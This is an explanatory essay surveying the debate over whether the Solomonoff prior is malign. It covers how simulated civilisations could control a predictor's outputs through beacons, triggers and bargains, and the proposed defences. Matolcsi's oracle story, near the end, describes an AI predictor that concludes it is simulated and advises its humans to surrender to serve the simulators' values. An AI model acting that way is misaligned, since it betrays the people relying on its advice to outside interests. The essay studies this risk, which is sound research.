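Cohen also objected to Christiano's idea that a civilisation could commit to the project with a probability of 1% and lose only about 7 bits. He compared this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%. The expected price falls to $1, but the buyer gets the shoes only one time in a hundred. Likewise, if the project isn't worth the resources it takes, a 1% chance of carrying it out shouldn't be worth 1% of those resources.

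Christiano replied that influence over a prediction is not proportional to weight, so agents with a large lead can get nearly all of the benefit with 1% of the effort. This also requires the user's beliefs about the agents to reflect the policy they committed to, including its 1% chance.

The reply works only if the agents have a comfortable lead. With the 400-bit lead in Christiano's illustration, losing 7 bits would make little difference. But on rough figures for the whole comparison, the agents could be just 4 bits ahead. Losing 7 would then leave them 3 bits behind, with about one-eighth of the intended hypothesis's weight.

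### What remained in dispute

Cohen had treated the agents as almost completely ignorant, but he came to accept that they can make some outputs more likely. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, a machine that computes the world is more likely to print that string, because many fairly simple rules copy something from the work tapes. He still thought their control would be very weak and imprecise.

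Cohen had originally penalised the agents 58 bits for the output channel, 18 because the output must not yet have begun and 40 because the agents must guess well how to control it. Christiano suggested a different kind of program, which searches many possible worlds for a conspicuous pattern that a civilisation could have made on purpose, and reads its data from there. In his reply, Cohen lowered the 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60, because he thought the output channel might be specified in a partly similar way. This brings the total to 43 bits.

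Cohen also agreed that Christiano's program would save a significant number of bits. But he noted that the program has to specify which beacon takes precedence when there are several, and how to turn a physical pattern into bits.

Christiano and Cohen also compared the search for beacons with the program that makes the anthropic update without agents, by searching directly for data streams worth influencing. Christiano thought the search for beacons was clearly simpler. Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the descriptions of the two searches differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

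They also disagreed about what a beacon has to beat. Like the commenter who objected in 2018 that choosing a target adds complexity to the agents' hypothesis, Cohen said that a beacon must do more than outdo an accidental camera, because it has to display that camera's recording. Cohen and Hutter later made this central to their criticism, calling the luck needed to broadcast the right data the main source of complexity in the agents' hypothesis. They also think Christiano was wrong to suggest that the complexity of locating a camera leaves room for a shorter explanation, since the agents face the same complexity when they choose a target. They report that he seemed to accept this in 2021 but that they have struggled to get clarity from him since.

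The number of bits needed to specify a target depends on how many targets the agents consider, which Christiano thought was a fairly small number when measured in bits. In his illustration, reading the camera directly takes 1,000 bits and reading the beacon takes 600. If the agents choose among 2^50 data streams, their total is 650 bits, still well below 1,000. If they choose among 2^500, it is 1,100, which is more than reading the camera directly takes. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how well the agents can work out who uses the prior and for what, and the write-only tape doesn't affect that.

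### Simple channels the agents cannot use

The agents may be unable to affect the simplest output channels. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses our universe as an example. Most of it is too far away for us to affect, and many of the simple ways to read data from it may involve those regions. Other channels may start producing output too early for the agents to control. A program that reads one Game of Life cell from the first step will have printed many bits before anyone evolves to control the cell. A commenter on the post imagined a program that prints the whole grid at every step. By the time intelligent life appeared, it would have printed more bits than anyone in our universe could ever read.

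The data rule out these programs because their early output doesn't match the camera's recording. The data also rule out simple programs that compute our own physics and start reading at the beginning of time. The intended hypothesis therefore can't use the easy channels either, and needs an awkward one that begins when the camera does. As Xu explains, following Christiano, the agents' channel only has to be simple compared with those of other programs that predict equally well. This objection therefore counts against both hypotheses, though it would count more heavily against the agents if they were confined to a small part of their world, far from any spot that is easy to describe.

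A channel might also change too fast for the agents to control. The simplest instruction may be to read a cell at every step of the Game of Life, but the agents could not simulate the Earth, work out the next bit and set the cell within a single step. Xu replies that they can compute the whole message in advance and play it back later at high speed. Playback still requires a machine that can set the cell to any value at every step, and the physics of their world may not allow one, just as limits such as the speed of light might rule one out in ours.

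In that case the agents would use the simplest channel they can control, perhaps one that the program reads every thousandth step. Skipping the steps in between takes a few extra bits. The intended hypothesis needs a similar number of extra bits to specify timing, because a camera does not deliver a bit at every step of fundamental physics. Only the agents have to build the playback machine. That requirement could exclude some worlds, but it adds little to the length of the program in the others.

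### When the reading starts

The agents need time to evolve, understand their physics and study other civilisations, so their program has to start reading very late. In the 2018 discussion of Mikulik's post, one commenter thought specifying such a late time would take a huge number of bits. This is true of an arbitrary time, since picking one step out of 10^60 takes about 200 bits.

But some late start times are easy to specify because, as Xu notes, some very large numbers, such as 10^60, have short descriptions. The agents can work out which steps these are and have their beacons ready for each. Real cameras aren't switched on at a round number of steps after the beginning of the universe, so the intended hypothesis's start time probably needs a longer description than the agents' does. The agents' remaining difficulty is that their civilisation has to last until the chosen step, or leave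 behind machinery that does.

The same commenter suggested a way to do without a start time. The program could watch one place until a particular trigger sequence appears there, then print whatever follows. The agents could take as long as they liked before displaying the trigger. The commenter had at first doubted that they could have so much time, but now found it plausible. A reply added that the intended hypothesis needs some way to specify when the camera starts, and that the agents' program can use the same method in its own world.

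The trigger must not be something that would appear by accident. If the program watches a cell for 10^30 steps and the cell behaves randomly, a trigger much shorter than 100 bits would probably turn up by chance. Writing out an arbitrary 100-bit trigger takes about 100 bits, but a list of prime numbers can be just as long and have a much shorter description. The agents can't find out which trigger a program is watching for, but they could display many simple ones in turn, each followed by the data. A program waiting for a later trigger would ignore everything before it.

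Start times may be a bigger problem for a different version of the argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* considers a program that reads its data from inside a simulation of our world that the agents are running. Wyeth credits Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, with noticing that a pointer to such a late moment may be too complicated. The program could avoid the pointer by waiting until intelligent life appears, but it would then have to contain a description of intelligence. It could use that description to find the predictor in our world directly, without the agents. Round numbers and trigger sequences avoid this problem because neither requires the program to recognise intelligence.

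Requiring the output to begin late still penalizes the agents' hypothesis somewhat. Cohen thought that most simple machines that produce life would start printing long before life appears, and his 18 bits were the penalty for picking out the exceptions. The intended hypothesis also incurs a penalty for starting late, so it would be wrong to count all 18 bits against the agents alone.

Cohen's doubt about motive counts only against the agents' program. The agents have to maintain their beacons for an immense time without ever learning whether any has worked, and only some share of civilisations would do this. The intended hypothesis doesn't depend on motive, because a camera records what is in front of it whether or not anyone cares about the universal prior.

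## Whether simulated agents could know, and would care, who uses the prior

Agents who can control their program's output still need to know whom to influence, and they have to want the result enough to devote resources to it. A 2024 objection by nostalgebraist concerns whether they could know whom to influence. Every world in the universal prior is computable, because a program computes it, but the prior itself is uncomputable.

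### Users whom no program can simulate

Suppose someone in another world owns a device that prints the exact value of M(x) on request. No program can reproduce the device's output, so no program can simulate that world for long once the owner starts acting on the predictions. Simulated agents can run only programs, so they can simulate only users who rely on a computable approximation to the prior.

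nostalgebraist then considered what a practical approximation would be like. Anyone who wants a prediction before the decision is due has to favour programs that run fast. The agents' world is extremely slow, since the program must compute the evolution of life, then a civilisation, then that civilisation's simulations of other worlds. A usable approximation would therefore give it very little weight. Some people propose running-time penalties as a deliberate repair, but on this view every real user already has one.

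The agents' simulations also create a loop. Take the predictor with a cut-off, which runs every program of N bits (about 10^30 programs if N is 100) for at most T steps. Suppose one of these programs computes the agents' world, and the agents simulate the user's predictor step by step to learn what it will predict. The predictor runs the agents' own program along with all the others, so the simulation would take longer than the program that contains it. Raising T doesn't help, because it also gives the agents more to simulate. They need a way to learn what the predictor will do without running it in full.

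The user has a similar difficulty. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth requires the user's world to be computable and adds that the user's reasoning about the agents is then presumably approximate too.

nostalgebraist worried that small errors in approximating the ideal prior could change the outcome completely, as in what mathematicians call a singular perturbation. The equation x − 1 = 0 has one solution, x = 1. Adding a tiny term to get 0.01x² + x − 1 = 0 produces two solutions, one near 1 and the other near −101. As the extra term shrinks, the second solution moves further away, and it disappears only when the term is exactly zero. The malign prior might be similar. In the ideal prior, the agents' program keeps its full weight however long it runs, but under any finite limit on computation, programs that simulate the whole predictor are excluded. Bit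 counts for the ideal prior might then be a poor guide even to very good approximations.

The objection fits a broader doubt about idealised reasoners. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, nostalgebraist argued that theories of such reasoners become irrelevant or useless once one deals properly with embeddedness, the fact that a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about.

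### Knowing without simulating

One reply to nostalgebraist's post was that agents can reason abstractly about a user instead of simulating one. People reason this way about the universal prior, which nobody can compute. Solomonoff proved a bound on its errors, and Christiano and Xu estimate which programs have more weight in it. Agents could similarly work out that a certain kind of civilisation would use a certain kind of predictor, and the agents could also work out which way they would like to push its predictions.

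This answers much of the objection, but knowing that users exist is easier than knowing what their cameras have recorded. A program has to print the recording bit for bit, and general conclusions about civilisations don't determine those bits. The recording may also depend on earlier predictions, if the user has acted on them.

Another reply was that chess programs cope with nested approximations. A program that looks ten moves ahead models an opponent who looks nine moves ahead, who models a player who looks eight ahead, and so on. None of these models is exact, but the program plays very well.

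However, cutting the recursion short could also protect the user. Agents can't affect the predictions of a user whose computing budget is too small to run any world with agents in it. A second user, with a larger budget, can run worlds with agents in them, but only agents who can simulate nobody bigger than the first user. Those agents see that nothing they do would matter, so they do nothing, and the second user is safe too. The same reasoning applies to a third user with a still larger budget, and so on. Chess avoids this problem because even the shallowest search produces a move. To avoid it, the agents have to draw conclusions about users with more computing power than they can simulate, so the chess reply depends on abstract reasoning as well.

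### Reflective oracles

Commenters also appealed to reflective oracles, which provide a consistent mathematical model of reasoners who predict one another. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle.

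Each question specifies a machine and a number p, and asks whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make that probability 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. The probability then equals p, which is the only case in which the oracle may toss a coin.

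Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that at least one assignment of the oracle's answers satisfies the rules for all machines at once. Such an assignment is a fixed point, meaning that if the machines act on the answers, their behaviour makes those answers correct.

The oracle lets agents choose well without simulating one another. Suppose an agent has two actions, with expected payoffs u(0) and u(1) on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. If u(1) is 0.8 and u(0) is 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. The payoffs may depend on other agents who choose the same way, but this causes no infinite regress, because each agent asks a single question instead of running the others' programs. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that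 such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

So it is not contradictory for a user and simulated agents to predict each other. The counter-reply in the thread was that the fixed points may carry no usable message. The self-contradicting machine gets a consistent answer, but that answer is a coin toss. The same happens in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If the agents want to steer a user who wants to avoid being steered, they might likewise be able to do no better than act at random.

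There can also be several fixed points. Suppose the agents will send a message only if they expect the user to give it weight, and the user will give it weight only if the agents are likely to send it. It is then consistent for the agents to stay silent and the user to give a message no weight, but it is also consistent for the agents to send a message and influence the user's prediction. Fallenstein and her co-authors found that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. The existence theorem therefore doesn't determine whether the user ends up in the harmless equilibrium or the harmful one.

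*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents who learn. It solves the grain of truth problem from game theory. A player who starts with a prior over the opponents' strategies can learn to predict them if the prior gives their actual strategies some probability. But the opponents also choose best responses to their own beliefs, so the set of strategies the prior covers must include best responses to beliefs about that same set. The paper uses a reflective oracle to construct such a set, which also contains every computable strategy. In known repeated games, the players eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

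The paper also shows that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which brings them closer to what real computers can do. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell from the guesses when they have settled. Solomonoff's predictions are also limit-computable once they are rescaled to add up to one.

But the results require all the players to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They think it is more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. A user and a civilisation in an unrelated world have much less in common. The players in these theorems also learn from a long history of interaction, whereas the simulated agents may get only one chance to influence an important decision.

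*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Hutter, applies the method to agents who predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it, and simpler universes get more weight. The paper builds reflective oracles into the hypotheses and shows that such agents can then form consistent predictions of one another. The programs in Solomonoff's original prior have no such oracle, so the agents inside them don't get this ability.

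### What it means to use the prior approximately

If real users have only approximations, it matters whether those approximations agree. Neth showed that they can disagree even in the long run, using a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

Every computable method of assigning probabilities to the next bit fails on some computable sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the method at each step and writing down the bit it considers less likely. The method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so the probability it assigns to the first n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows. The universal prior, by contrast, gives every computable sequence some weight.

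A second approximation may learn that sequence easily and fail on a different one. The usual guarantee of convergence doesn't apply, because the two methods disagree about which events have probability zero. Neth adds that one of them must then assign some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data. This can happen whether they approximate priors based on different reference languages or the same prior in different ways.

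Two people could therefore both use the universal prior approximately and disagree for ever about what to predict. Whether their predictions are malign also depends on which programs each approximation keeps and how much weight it gives them. The agents have to consider different approximations as well as different languages. This makes a particular user harder to identify, although the agents can concentrate on the approximations that favour their own world.

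A user might answer that they only use the approximation to report probabilities, and that their real beliefs follow the ideal prior. Neth doubts that anyone can hold such beliefs, because a physical reasoner can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

Putnam's construction also resembles the loop that troubled nostalgebraist. A world that runs the user's predictor and always does the opposite of what it predicts must have zero weight in that predictor. Christiano's agents instead match the data until an important moment, so the theorem doesn't exclude them. It does show that some adversaries who understand a user perfectly cannot influence that user's beliefs.

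### Whether the effort is worthwhile

Even agents who can identify a user may not find it worthwhile to influence that user. One commenter told Christiano that the agents would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find the users, and perhaps their own universe to choose an output channel, and would gain only a small influence over somebody's beliefs. They might prefer to use the computing power to run happy copies of themselves.

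Christiano thought the search itself would be easy enough, and pointed out that the project can be too hard in most worlds without affecting the argument much. If it is too hard in 90% of them, the agents' side loses only 3.3 bits. But such obstacles add up, and ten independent ones would take away 33 bits. The rough figures put the agents 4 to 14 bits ahead, so one obstacle of this size would remove most of the smallest lead, and five would reverse the largest.

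A commenter under Wyeth's post objected that the universal prior doesn't penalize programs for how much computation they use. That is true, but a program's inhabitants may still have to choose how to use limited matter and energy, unless their physics gives them unlimited resources. Christiano answers that small worlds don't matter to the argument, because it is enough if some inhabitants of very large worlds care about what happens in small ones.

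The agents also have no reason to try to influence predictions unless someone somewhere uses the universal prior or something close to it. Users of an approximation are more promising targets than exact users because the agents might be able to simulate them, though these users may give the agents' slow world hardly any weight.

### Rivals and bargains

Different civilisations may want different predictions, and their efforts can cancel out, removing a bias without making the predictor accurate. Suppose the correct next bit is 0, agents hold 99.9% of the weight, and half of that weight favours each answer. The predictor then assigns each bit a probability of about 50%, so the user still hasn't learned the answer.

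The groups also won't usually be evenly matched. A few worlds with very short descriptions may matter more than all the rest. The alignment researcher Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, thought a user in this position would have strong reasons to work out the distribution of the interventions instead of assuming they cancel.

Another commenter argued that this is impossible. If every kind of simulator exists somewhere, the hypothesis that one is in a simulation predicts everything, so one can't infer from it what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that even if simulators fail to coordinate, their values may have something in common. The universal prior supports this reply because it gives the simulators unequal weights. A user may be unable to work out what the simulators want, but the prior still gives more weight to some of their goals than to others.

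Competition might also discourage agents from trying. Christiano considered this objection self-defeating. If few agents interfere, each gets a lot of influence, which attracts others. If so many interfere that the rewards are small, the prior is already malign. He expected manipulators to end up with a large majority of the weight.

The manipulators' share of the total weight depends on how the value of influence compares with the resources needed to gain it. Suppose there are plenty of potential manipulators, and the first would gain influence worth 100 times the resources it spends. If influence is proportional to share of weight, more will join until each one's share has fallen to a hundredth of what the first would have had alone. Manipulators then hold 99% of the total. If the first would gain only twice what it spends, they stop at 50%, and if it would gain less than it spends, none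 of them begins. Christiano's conclusion therefore requires influence to be worth far more than the resources needed to gain it.

Rival civilisations could also reach a bargain. They can't communicate, so each would have to work out what the others would accept and act accordingly. Christiano expected them to use their combined influence for some compromise between their values, but recognised that few people shared his confidence. Such a bargain would remove whatever protection cancellation gives, since all the agents would use their influence towards the same end.

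Wyeth doubted that coordination would be easy, because civilisations in computable worlds have no oracle for the universal prior and may struggle to reason about one another. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because it expects the copy to make the same choice. This could help civilisations coordinate if they reason in much the same way, but it gives less reason to expect agreement among very different ones.

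### Matching the recording exactly

Christiano thought the greatest difficulty might arise when an exact simulation of our history predicts much better than one that takes less computation. Even a small disadvantage in prediction grows with the amount of data. Suppose the intended hypothesis gets every bit of a recording right, while the agents' less expensive model cannot predict one bit in a million. The agents can output both possible values in different places, but each uncertain bit halves the weight of the programs that still match. After a billion bits, the agents have lost 1,000 bits relative to the intended hypothesis, more than twice the 400-bit lead in Christiano's illustration of beacons.

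The agents can avoid this loss by computing our world as exactly as the intended hypothesis does. A civilisation in a vast world might have enough computing power for this, but it would need to do the same for every user it hoped to influence. Truly random events don't put the agents at a disadvantage, because the intended hypothesis can't predict them either.

Christiano conceded that the resources needed for exact simulation could make the universal prior benign once it is conditioned on real data. He thought this would do little to protect a user who only reasons about the prior, since such a user can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can. People or machines trying to imitate the ideal predictor could then remain vulnerable even if the predictor itself were safe.

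### Refusing to be influenced

A commenter under Wyeth's post suggested that the trouble comes from bad decision theory. The commenter argued that agents have a reason to simulate a user only if they expect the user to respond, so they should leave alone a user who is committed to ignoring them. That user can then conclude that the observations probably come from the real world. The commenter supposed that the user could evaluate a choice by asking what would follow if people who reason that way always made it, but admitted that nobody had formalized this idea.

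Another commenter replied that a decision theory needs a model of the situation before it can recommend anything, and that this model comes from the prior, which may be malign. The agents' influence takes the form of ordinary beliefs about the world, so the user can't single it out and ignore it. The commenter asked the defender to imagine a world model that suddenly predicts that most of the available actions will lead to disaster. Even the suspicion that one's beliefs have been manipulated has to come from the prior.

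A user's beliefs can matter more than his decision theory. Causal decision theory judges an action only by the effects it would bring about, and some people expect it to protect users from bargains with other worlds. In the same discussion, a commenter described a user who believes that 99.9% of his copies are in simulations that reward obedience. Under causal decision theory, he should obey, because he expects obedience to cause the reward. A reply pointed out that he would learn something if the reward failed to arrive. That helps if he can reverse what he did, but he may already have handed over control of something important.

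Refusal works best against threats and bribes, where the user can tell that somebody is asking for something. If an engineer asks whether a dam will survive a flood, and the predictor wrongly predicts that it will, there is no request to refuse. The engineer could ignore every forecast that bears on an important decision, but would then have no use for the predictor. Also, a commitment to refuse deters the agents only if they know about it, and agents who cannot fully simulate the user may never find out.

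## Whether the problem is the prior or any reasoner that might be simulated

The dam engineer would be no better off if the forecast came from another very capable predictor that had concluded it was probably inside a simulation. The universal prior may be only one example of a wider problem. If so, switching to another prior would not help, and people would have to change how they use forecasts or how predictors reason about their own place in the world.

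### An honest oracle

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes this case with a story. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and the humans ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

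The humans would almost certainly win a war, and the demands are unjust, so war looks better. But the oracle also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that a mind is probably simulated if advanced civilisations simulate enough minds like it. Simulating just an oracle and its observations would take little compute, and some civilisation might run millions of these simulations for every real crisis, so real oracles will think they are probably simulated. The simulators play the same role as the simulated agents in Christiano's argument.

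The oracle then works out what the simulators probably want. It finds that human values are unusual and the aliens' are more common, so most simulators would favour the aliens. They would show it a disapproving President if it recommended war and an approving one if it recommended surrender. The oracle therefore reports that surrender is more likely to win approval, and the humans hand over the territory.

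The scenario doesn't depend on short programs. The simulators can live in a universe like ours, as long as they run enough copies. Matolcsi needs the universal prior only if the universe is infinite. In that case there are infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so "most" is undefined until one assigns them weights. The universal prior weights them by how simply one can describe a universe and a moment within it. Matolcsi finds it very strange to weight moments this way. A friend who believed in it once said that making the hottest object in the known universe must have been good for our souls, because moments near such a conspicuous event are easier to describe.

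One commenter objected that the oracle makes an elementary error when it decides it is simulated. Matolcsi replied that the oracle is not making an error, because most beings in its position are simulated and it honestly reports what it expects to see. Another commenter doubted that anyone could infer the simulators' values. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would welcome giving power to an AI that estimates the mix of simulators' values and serves that mix.

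He thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. A decision in the real world can affect a large part of a universe, whereas a decision in a cheap simulation affects very little. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for each real one, and the real one is a billion times as important as any of them. With some made-up approval rates, the answers are:

| | Approval after war | Approval after surrender |
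|---|---|---|
| In the real crisis | 90% | 10% |
| In a simulated crisis | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all crises | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% |
| Average weighted by importance | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The oracle reports the third row, but the humans need the fourth.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi goes further, saying this problem affects every formal prior he can think of. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilisation spends a billionth of its resources simulating minds that believe they live at a decisive time in their species' history. He argues that the simulated minds would still vastly outweigh the real ones. Rough arithmetic supports him. Eight billion human brains use about 160 billion watts, which is 4 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output, and a thousand years is a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime. So even if every star had a civilisation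 like ours, real minds in their decisive millennium would use about 4 × 10^-23 of the available energy. The expected share for simulations, a billionth of a billionth, is 25,000 times as much.

Matolcsi stops assigning probabilities to such questions and instead asks which bet or action is at issue. In practice, he acts mostly as if he were not in a simulation.

### Why the oracle and the farmer disagree

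In Matolcsi's story, a poor farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens argues with the oracle. He asks why anyone who only wanted to influence an oracle would simulate a farmer's life in such detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed. The farmer and the oracle live through the same events, but they reach different conclusions about whether the world is real because each reasons from a different point of view.

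Vanessa Kosoy thinks this kind of disagreement shows what has gone wrong. She blames three conditions. One is a preference for simple explanations, which any powerful learner needs. Another is the AI's ability to work out which civilisations run simulations. She thinks it would be dangerous to rely on an AI lacking this ability, because a later AI may have it. That leaves the use of Cartesian hypotheses, which describe only the reasoner's own observations.

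Kosoy explained the difficulty to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 podcast interview. The laws of physics describe particles and fields but don't specify what a particular camera will show. A Cartesian reasoner has to add bridge rules, which include the pointer and translate the physical state of the world into the reasoner's observations. These rules can be far more complicated than the laws. A beacon in the simulators' world needs a much simpler translation. If that translation is 100 bits shorter, the reasoner is practically certain that it is simulated. Kosoy and Appel add in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that learning from mistakes doesn't remove this advantage if the malign hypothesis predicts well.

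Her other example is a towel thrown over a camera. A Cartesian reasoner has to take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and that a constant of nature then changes. The condition "every pixel is black" takes only a few bits to describe in terms of the reasoner's observations. Describing it in terms of physics would be extremely complicated, because the description would have to specify one particular camera and towel.

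If Kosoy is right, a reasoner without this bias towards its own viewpoint should be much safer. But Matolcsi's oracle could reach its conclusion just by counting copies of itself, without translating anything into pixels.

### Wei Dai's comparison

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth uses the name Predictoria for the world where someone relies on the universal prior, and Adversaria for a simple world whose civilisation wants to influence that person. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes that the two worlds have the same laws but different starting conditions. Adversaria's civilisation has spread through its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Dai pictures each one as a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The two hypotheses then have these lengths:

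Real Predictoria = laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + pointer to the planet

Simulated Predictoria = laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + pointer to one simulation

The bits for the laws cancel when the two totals are compared, and Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the second total because it develops from the starting conditions. The totals are close if the starting conditions take about as many bits in both worlds and a reconstruction is about as easy to locate as the original. Dai adds that civilisations that reach Predictoria's stage must be fairly likely to go on to run such simulations.

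For example, suppose each universe has 10^24 planets and picking out any one of them takes 80 bits. A single reconstruction then has the same weight as the real planet, and a trillion of them together have a 40-bit advantage. If only one such civilisation in 1,000 runs simulations, the advantage falls by 10 bits. If that civilisation also divides its efforts equally among a billion target worlds, the advantage falls by another 30 bits, and the real and simulated Predictorias have equal weight.

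A reply under Wyeth's post denies that running a trillion simulations gives a trillion times the weight of running one. Whether it does depends on how many bits the pointers to the simulations take. The weights of all the pointers into one world add up to at most 1, so if the easiest location takes 20 bits to specify, any number of extra copies elsewhere can raise the total weight by a factor of at most 2^20, or about a million. But if every location takes 80 bits, as in the example, a trillion copies do have a trillion times the weight of one.

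Dai also explains how the simulators could keep their share over time. After intervening in a simulation, they can shut it down and reuse its resources for a new one that matches Predictoria's undisturbed history. The simulations would then still outweigh Predictoria even if it went centuries without seeing anything odd.

This version of the argument assumes much less than Christiano's. It doesn't require Adversaria's physics to be simpler than ours, or its people to guess which spot a program reads. This supports Matolcsi's view that the number of simulations could be enough by itself. But the conclusion now also depends on how many civilisations would reconstruct other people's planets, and nobody has evidence about that.

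### Wyeth's doubts and Steiner's estimate

Wyeth at first rejected the malign prior argument because he thought the universal prior was a correct way to reason, so beliefs based on it should not be open to attack. Conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, changed his mind. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data go to a computer, so it treats its position inside a robot as a remarkable coincidence.

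Wyeth compares this to an argument for intelligent design. Someone who believes that minds exist apart from the physical world might be astonished to be a thinking being instead of a rock, and infer that a creator must have wanted them to exist. Wyeth used to think that a preference for simplicity would protect Solomonoff induction from this reasoning, but he now thinks misplaced surprise could lead it to a similar conclusion.

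Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its people must care very much about other mathematical worlds, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they may have to coordinate with rivals. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. Even if all this holds, he thinks Adversaria has no large initial advantage and loses weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

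Charlie Steiner expected to find that the prior was not particularly malign, and was surprised when his calculation showed the opposite. A person who lives for 80 years and receives 10 million bits a second takes in about 10^16 bits. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so a direct description of the planet would be far longer than the data it is supposed to explain. Steiner guessed that a program that computes the entire universe would need a few hundred bits for the universe and under a few thousand for a simple computer's design and the rules for reading it.

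The rest of the program has to single out one computer among all the similar ones, while the simulators only need to single out one among those that use the universal prior. If there are N similar computers and k of them use the prior, the simulators save the base-2 logarithm of N/k, in bits. If only one of 10^24 computers uses the prior, they save about 80 bits. If all of them use it, the simulators save nothing, and Steiner thinks each user is probably safe. An unusual user, such as the first person to base a crucial decision on the prior, would still be in danger.

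Steiner also counts computers across all branches of a quantum multiverse, which could make N enormous and the pointer millions of bits long. This seems unlikely to give the simulators a similarly large advantage, because if one user consults the prior, near-copies of that user in countless other branches presumably do too, so k grows along with N.

He was about 85% confident in his conclusion, but he didn't think it mattered for AI safety, because nobody has a device that computes the universal prior. Practical approximations aren't affected by worlds they can't simulate, and he thought it would be very hard to work out by abstract reasoning what the inhabitants of those worlds want. Kosoy agrees with him about the ideal prior but expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to be able to work this out without simulating those worlds.

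### Whether the reasoner is simply right

Wyeth's original objection still needs an answer. If a sound reasoner concludes that it is probably simulated, perhaps we should believe it.

One reason not to is that the reasoner lacks information its users have. Christiano's agents make the anthropic update, but a Cartesian reasoner's intended hypothesis does not. If it could, both sides would save the same number of bits, and the agents' program would still need bits to specify its world, output channel and motive. On the rough figures used earlier, that would make it 112 + 16 + 10 = 138 bits longer than the intended hypothesis, instead of slightly shorter. The agents' program was therefore shorter only because the reasoner was missing information, and a better-informed reasoner would not have been convinced. This doesn't affect Dai's comparison, because his reconstructed planets contain predictors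 too.

It is also unclear what would make the belief correct, since Adversaria's weight depends on the reference language. A commenter under Wyeth's post argued that if the user's prior is correct, the simulators are in effect offering a trade, but if it gives their world too much weight, they are running a scam. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, one commenter compared choosing a prior to choosing ethical values, where some choices are more natural than others but none is simply true. Matolcsi thought there might be an objective measure of how real each world is, but added that simulators could manipulate one's probabilities even if there were.

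A correct belief can still lead to a bad decision. Matolcsi's oracle could give perfectly accurate probabilities and still give advice that is disastrous for the humans in the one crisis where the stakes are highest.

### Reasoners that are part of the world

If the problem comes partly from missing information, the natural fix is to build a reasoner that models itself as a physical part of the world. Researchers call this embedded agency, or naturalised induction when it concerns prediction.

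Hutter's AIXI, the usual model of an ideal agent, combines universal induction with planning. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. They studied the most direct way to put the agent inside its environment, which is to have the universal prior predict the agent's own actions along with its observations. This can fail even in a very simple environment where each observation repeats the previous action. If an adversary chooses the actions, the agent may never learn the rule. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one fixes this for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose actions that cause this failure itself.

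Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, considered a more ambitious fix in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Her naturalised inductor would make the anthropic update itself, by identifying which inductors in the universe receive the data it has seen and predicting what they see next. This removes the advantage that Christiano's agents had, but they can respond by building their own inductors and feeding each one a plausible recording followed by a message of their choice. If they build enough, most inductors with our data will belong to these agents.

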